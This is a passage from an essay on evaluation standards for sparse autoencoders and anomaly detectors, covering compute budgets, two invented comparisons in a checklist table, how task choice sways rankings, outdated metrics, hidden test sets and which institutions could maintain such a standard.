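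For SAEs, most of the compute goes to repeated training runs. Suppose a team compares two designs, each with one null baseline, and trains each version five times. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed, those 20 runs would take 240 hours on one GPU. Naming latents from the new design requires five more runs, or 60 hours. If compute grows with the number of latents to the power of 1.65, repeating the 20 runs with SAEs four times as large would take almost ten times as long, about 2,360 hours, while repeating them at a quarter of the size would add only about 24 hours. Most teams therefore have enough compute for the scalability part only if they start with their largest SAE and then test smaller ones.

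### Two invented comparisons

In the first invented example, a team claims that its new SAE design, with 64,000 latents, recognises concepts better than an older design with 16,000. In the second, a team claims that its camera monitor for warehouse robots finds hazards better than a plain autoencoder.

| Requirement | SAE comparison | Detector comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Pass: one-latent probing accuracy, with 0.01 as the smallest difference that matters | Pass: AUROC, with 0.01 as the smallest difference that matters |
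| Data | Pass: separate tasks for tuning and testing | Pass: 9,800 normal images and 200 hazards, none used in training |
| Selection | Pass: settings chosen on the tuning tasks | **Fail:** best checkpoint by test AUROC for the monitor, last checkpoint for the autoencoder |
| Budget | Pass: eight settings per design | **Fail:** 40 checkpoints tried against one |
| Metrics | Pass: chance level, reconstruction and L0 reported | Pass: recall at a 1% false positive rate included |
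| Baselines | **Fail:** no lead left after subtracting the null scores | Pass: an untrained version of the monitor scores far lower |
| Repeats | Pass: 0.742 against 0.716, interval for the lead 0.016 to 0.036 | Pass: 0.931 against 0.902, interval for the lead 0.014 to 0.044 |
| Failures | Pass: one crashed run, 9% dead latents | Pass: most hazards missed in dim light |
| Rerun | Pass: 0.741 | Pass: 0.930 |
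| Scalability | **Fail:** each design tested at one size only | Not claimed |
| Interpretability | **Fail:** 5 of 12 named latents do not recur in all nine further runs | Not claimed |

The new SAE's lead of 0.026 would appear again with other seeds, but it comes from having more latents to choose from. The frozen encoders, which serve as null baselines, score 0.668 with 64,000 latents and 0.640 with 16,000, so the new design is 0.074 above its baseline and the older one is 0.076 above its own. The team can check this directly by training the older design with 64,000 latents too. If it then scores 0.741, the team can still recommend a wider dictionary, but it has no evidence for the new design. The team should also withdraw the five names or present them as observations from a single run.

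Rerunning the published script reproduces the detector comparison because the script contains the faulty selection rule. When the team chooses both methods' checkpoints by their error on normal validation images, the claimed improvement disappears: the monitor scores 0.896 and the autoencoder 0.903, with an interval for the difference from −0.022 to 0.008. If the team had reported only the average scores and a link to its code, a reviewer would probably have missed the problem.

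### The case against one standard

An operator who needs one early alarm per fault and an engineer who needs to locate the whole fault want different detectors. An investigator who only reads an SAE's latents can tolerate wrong directions that would ruin an attempt to edit the model. A standard that applied one metric to all these uses would favour whichever use its designers had in mind. The core therefore sets rules for choosing and reporting metrics, and leaves the choice of metrics to task profiles, such as "SAE for monitoring", "SAE for editing" or "detector with one alarm per event".

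The choice of tasks can determine which method ranks first, even within one profile. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed on several common benchmarks that choosing different tasks can significantly change the relative performance of algorithms. Suppose detector A scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 on four tasks, and detector B scores 0.78, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.73. A has the higher average, 0.788 against 0.775, although B is better on three of the four tasks. Without the first task, B has the higher average, 0.773 against 0.750. A profile should therefore require results for every task and a new ranking with each task left out in turn. A team could call its method the best overall only if it stays first in every ranking.

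Metrics also go out of date. A standard that adopted SAEBench in 2025 would have required SCR and TPP, which Chanin advised researchers in May 2026 to drop. Formal standards are slow to correct. To speed up its AI standards, CEN-CENELEC decided to skip the final vote whenever the preceding enquiry is positive. Comments from that enquiry then wait for the next version, according to its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The core could go through such a process because it should change little. Tasks and metrics belong in numbered versions that a smaller group can revise each year, with scores compared only within a version. Each revision means running the older methods again, which would take about 420 hours for seven SAE designs with five seeds each, at 12 hours per SAE and not counting baselines.

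Any fixed test also becomes less useful as researchers adapt to it, even if nobody trains on it. If a team submits many equally good detectors, luck will inflate the best score, as it does when a team picks the best of many checkpoints. Hidden test sets prevent teams from tuning on the labels directly, and a limit on submissions reduces the slower overfitting that comes from repeated scoring to a small amount.

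The maintainers have to hide different things for different methods. For failure clusters, they can publish the failing images and keep the planted causes secret. For synthetic activations, they can publish the vectors, hide the true directions, and easily generate a fresh test with a new seed. SAEs for real language models need a public model to train on, so only the probing texts and the facts to edit can stay secret. Detectors take the most work, because the maintainers have to collect new anomalies, run other people's software on their own machines, and replace the data when it leaks.

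NIST is building such an infrastructure, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers submit models, NIST tests them on data the developers cannot see, and anyone can read the results. NIST planned to start testing in summer 2026 with quantum dots, genomic data and events in video, and to accept only a very limited number of outside tests at first. The programme also tests models on data that others provide, so a carmaker with recordings of real failures could offer them as a later task. NIST warns against expecting results on its few tasks to carry over to new data.

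No single organisation is well placed to do all of this. ISO/IEC or CEN-CENELEC could maintain the text of the standard's core, but they do not have the computing hardware to run the tests. The teams that maintain the public code for OpenOOD, TSB-AD and SAEBench know the tasks best, though some of them also develop methods that compete on their own benchmarks. They could write the task profiles and the open tests, while an institute such as NIST keeps the hidden data and runs the submissions. The hidden tests would need to be renewed to avoid eventually becoming another fixed benchmark, so funding would have to cover staff as well as computing time.
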